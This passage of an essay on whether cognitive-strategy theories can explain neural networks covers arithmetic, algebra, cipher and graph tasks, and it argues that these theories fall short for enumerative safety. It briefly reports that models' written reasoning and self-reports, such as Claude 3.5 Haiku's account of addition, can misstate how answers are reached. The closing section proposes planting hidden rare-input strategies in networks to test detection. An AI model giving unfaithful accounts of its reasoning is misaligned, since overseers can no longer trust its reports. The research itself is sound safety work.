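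R = max(q<sub>ℓ</sub>/ℓ)/∑(q<sub>ℓ</sub>/ℓ)

R is 1 if every training gap has the same length and about 0.14 if the gaps are spread equally over lengths 10 to 19. The network learns to look for the marker if R is below a threshold, and the threshold falls as the number of different markers grows. The proof covers a one-layer network after two large training steps, so it does not establish the threshold for a language model.

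Russin and colleagues found that varied data can also produce both strategies in one network. They trained networks on 100 orders of the same items. The networks learned the ranks when a few orders dominated, and they learned to reason from the statements when all orders were equally common. Over a broad range in between, they did both well.

A network's use of a strategy can also rise and fall during training, as a child's does. *A Small Math Model* (2025) describes a network that learns to add using finger counting as one of its strategies. Its use of finger counting peaks and then gradually declines to zero. Introducing addition too early caused some destructive interference, but the network soon recovered.

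### Explaining strategies by the task

Sometimes the structure of a task rules out most strategies. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) gave networks sums in which the quantity each letter stood for changed from sequence to sequence. The sums followed the rules of a *group*, a kind of mathematical structure. Adding hours on a clock is one example.

For example, suppose that b, k and m stand for 0, 1 and 2 on a three-hour clock. The fact "kb = k" shows that b is zero, so "bm" must be m. If the network has also seen "kk = m", it can work out "km" by elimination. Adding different hours to k always gives different answers, and "kb" and "kk" already give k and m, so "km" must be b.

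A language model can store a position on a dial for the number 36, but a network cannot do this for a letter whose meaning keeps changing. Todd and colleagues found that their networks did not use dials. They used rules about how the letters relate to each other. The researchers calculated how many problems each rule could solve, counting only problems that the rules above it could not, and then tested one network on problems designed for each rule:

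| Rule | Share of training problems | Share of new problems without copying | Network's accuracy on the rule's own problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the answer to the same sum | 67.9% | | 100% |
| Copy the answer to the sum with its letters swapped | 12.1% | | 98–99% |
| Recognise zero | 4.2% | 28.7% | 99–100% |
| Eliminate impossible answers | 2.7% | 39.1% | 92–97% |
| Combine several facts | 3.6% | 16.9% | 57–60% |
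| All the rules | 90.4% | 84.7% | |
| The network itself | 92.4% | 87.3% | |

The table shows what each rule could solve, whether or not the network used the rule to solve it. The network was only 57% to 60% accurate on problems that required combining facts, so the rule for combining facts probably explains fewer correct answers than its listed 16.9%. The rules therefore probably leave more unexplained than the apparent two or three percentage points.

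The task also helps explain the order of learning. Across training runs, the networks learned to copy first, then to recognise zero reliably and to eliminate answers, and finally to combine facts.

A task analysis can also predict errors without identifying any procedure. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant, such as decoding a cipher that shifts every letter by the same number of places. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents the 2023 paper as an analysis at Marr's computational level.

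An invented example shows why a sentence's likelihood could matter. Suppose a model's imperfect decoding favours the right sentence over a wrong one by 10 to 1. If both sentences are equally common, the right one has a probability of 91%. If the wrong sentence is 50 times as common, the probability of the right one falls to 17%. With perfect decoding, the sentences' frequency would make no difference.

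Experiments confirmed the prediction in several language models. McCoy, Yao and colleagues then tested a preview of o1, a model OpenAI had also trained to reason, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to write more reasoning when the answer was unlikely. It did much better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word.

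McCoy and colleagues take both the improvement and the remaining errors as support for their approach, because o1's training rewarded reasoning as well as prediction. This is plausible, but a theory with two influences cannot predict much until it specifies how strong each one is. The figures also come from a 2024 system, so they do not show how large the effect is in newer models.

### One strategy per answer, or all of them

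Cognitive theories that assume a mind selects one strategy at a time are the hardest to apply to neural networks. Children mostly use one strategy per trial, whereas in language models the effects of different heuristic neurons add together on the same input.

The algebra networks combine rules in this way. One attention head does most of the copying. When Todd and colleagues inserted a copy of an earlier sum with a wrong answer, this head raised the logits of both answers. For sums with a zero, another head raises the logits of both letters in the question, and the copying head lowers the logit of the letter that stands for zero. Neither effect determines the answer alone.

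Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, found a similar combination in networks trained to detect whether a path connects two points in a diagram. In a simplified transformer, the weights divide into two channels, one that follows connections step by step and another that favours points with many connections, whether or not a path joins them. Both channels operate on every problem, and the training data determine which becomes stronger.

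None of these circuits needs a separate step to select a strategy, so the regress objection does not apply to them. They are closer to single-process models of decision-making, such as parallel constraint satisfaction. Naganna and colleagues found that arithmetic in symbols, code and words shares important neurons, and that the overlap was greatest when they counted only the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. This sharing also fits a single process, though a toolbox could contain shared parts.

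Race models such as Logan's resemble neural networks in that neither needs a separate mechanism to choose between processes. But in a standard transformer, every layer runs before the answer appears, so no process can win by finishing early. A race may better describe training, where the circuit that forms first can hinder the development of a competing one.

Toolbox models may still apply when a language model writes out its reasoning, since it can follow one method in one attempt and another in the next. Russin and colleagues gave models statements that reversed a familiar order, such as "trucks are larger than windmills". In 98 of 110 combinations of model and topic, accuracy rose when the model had more room to reason. The model might switch from relying on remembered sizes to relying on the statements, or it might gradually give the statements more weight, and we can't tell which from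 average accuracy.

A better test would compare the intact network with the same network when only one strategy is working. Suppose that strategies A and B give the following probabilities to three possible answers:

| Answer | A alone | B alone | A or B, half the time each | Logits added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 45% | 10% | 27.5% | 15% |
| 95 | 45% | 45% | 45% | 69% |
| 96 | 10% | 45% | 27.5% | 15% |

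In a toolbox model, the system uses one strategy at a time, so the probability of an answer cannot exceed the higher of the probabilities that the two strategies give it. If the strategies instead add their logits, an answer to which both give moderate probability can become much more likely than under either alone. A result like the 69% for 95 would be strong evidence against a toolbox model.

By this test, the success of Wurgaft and colleagues' theory does not show that strategies add together. Their formula averages probabilities, as in the fourth column, and someone who saw only sampled answers could not tell this average from a random choice between strategies.

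Researchers could also measure how much each strategy contributes to the logits on each problem. In a toolbox, each strategy would contribute almost everything or almost nothing, while an ensemble would produce many intermediate contributions. Both tests require interventions that disable one strategy, leave the other intact, and don't cause backup components to take over.

### What researchers can do with a network

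Unlike psychologists studying a child, researchers studying a network can remove its memory of 3 + 6 or retrain it from scratch on different training data. They can repeat either experiment as many times as they like.

Russin and colleagues' study of learning shows the advantage of being able to disable specific parts of a network. In an earlier experiment by Frank and colleagues, people took midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs conscious memory, before learning the order of a set of items. They later did better on new pairs of those items than people who had not taken the drug. The result suggests that conscious reasoning had been competing with the gradual learning of ranks, but each group had only 11 people, and a drug can have many effects. Russin and colleagues tested the same idea by disabling two attention heads in each network during learning. The networks then also did better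 on new pairs of familiar items, but worse on new items.

Exact control over a network's activations doesn't guarantee control over its strategy. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied addition in three versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B from successive stages of its training. Probes could read from the activations whether a column needed a carried 1. Dalton then tried to change this information so that only one digit of the answer would change. Activation patching never produced the expected answer, and another method produced it for 1.6% of 64 problem pairs in the earliest version and 12.5% in the final one. The model may spread the carry over many activations or not use a carry in this sense, or Dalton may have intervened in the wrong places.

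Self-reports are weaker evidence of the strategies used by networks than of those used by children, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of how it adds suggests. Shah and colleagues review further evidence that written reasoning can leave out the real cause of an answer or justify an answer the model has already reached.

Researchers can test whether the reasoning a model writes before it answers affects the answer, which is an advantage over a child's later report. Dalton gave each version of Olmo reasoning written by the others. All three were more accurate with the final version's reasoning than with reasoning from the earlier versions. Blocking the final version's access to statements about carrying also changed its later predictions more than blocking random statements did. The written steps therefore have some influence on the answer, but they may not fully describe how the model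 reaches it.

### From typical behaviour to safety

Cognitive models are meant to predict typical behaviour and common errors. Repair theory was an advance even though it missed most of the known subtraction bugs, and its designers never claimed that it covered every bug a pupil could have. Enumerative safety requires the claim that a model has no strategies beyond those listed, because one rare strategy could make the model dangerous.

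Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting networks show how easily random tests can miss a rare failure. The simpler networks had perfect measured accuracy but could not sort a scrambled list of consecutive numbers, which a user might easily ask them to do. If 16 numbers are drawn at random from 1 to 512, the probability that they are consecutive is about 6 × 10<sup>−28</sup>. The networks were trained on about 250 million lists, so their training almost certainly never included such a list, and random tests almost certainly wouldn't either.

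Even for less extreme cases, random testing guarantees only a modest amount. If a model passes all of n independent tests, a researcher can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After a million passed tests, the rate could still be three in a million, or 3,000 failures in a billion uses. The guarantee also fails when the uses differ from the tests. Ye and colleagues' networks were almost perfect on new random diagrams but got almost none right when the diagram consisted of two separate chains.

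A defender of the cognitive approach can reply that a good generator would do more than predict averages. It would tell researchers every strategy that a given kind of network could learn from given data, so they could check each one, including those that never appear in tests. A theory of how the sorting networks work already helps in this way, because someone who knows that the simpler networks have trouble with small gaps can construct the list of consecutive numbers without waiting for it to turn up.

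Ye and colleagues proved one such limit. Their simplified transformer with L layers and no negative weights cannot be right about all diagrams in which connected points lie more than 3<sup>L</sup> steps apart. For two layers, the limit is nine steps, whatever the training data. Kawata and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a network will copy correctly for every combination of gaps up to a maximum length, including combinations absent from training.

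But these proofs depend on simplified networks and tasks with a complete mathematical definition. Nobody has a comparable description of everything a language model might learn from general text. Todd and colleagues could not fully account for a small network's answers even though they had designed the task. An unexplained gap of two or three percentage points would be small in psychology, but in a neural network it could include the effects of a dangerous strategy.

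A generator would also have to cover every set of starting weights that developers might use, because networks trained on the same data can learn different algorithms. It would also have to account for how the strategies combine, as an inventory of features would.

It would also be hard to know when a generator had passed enough tests. Correctly predicting a thousand common strategies is weak evidence that it would predict a rare one. Researchers could test this more directly by training networks to contain a known strategy for very rare inputs, then asking a second team to derive that strategy from the training data and the theory. They would need to try this with many kinds of hidden strategy, and even if the generator predicted them all, it might still miss kinds that nobody had thought to plant.
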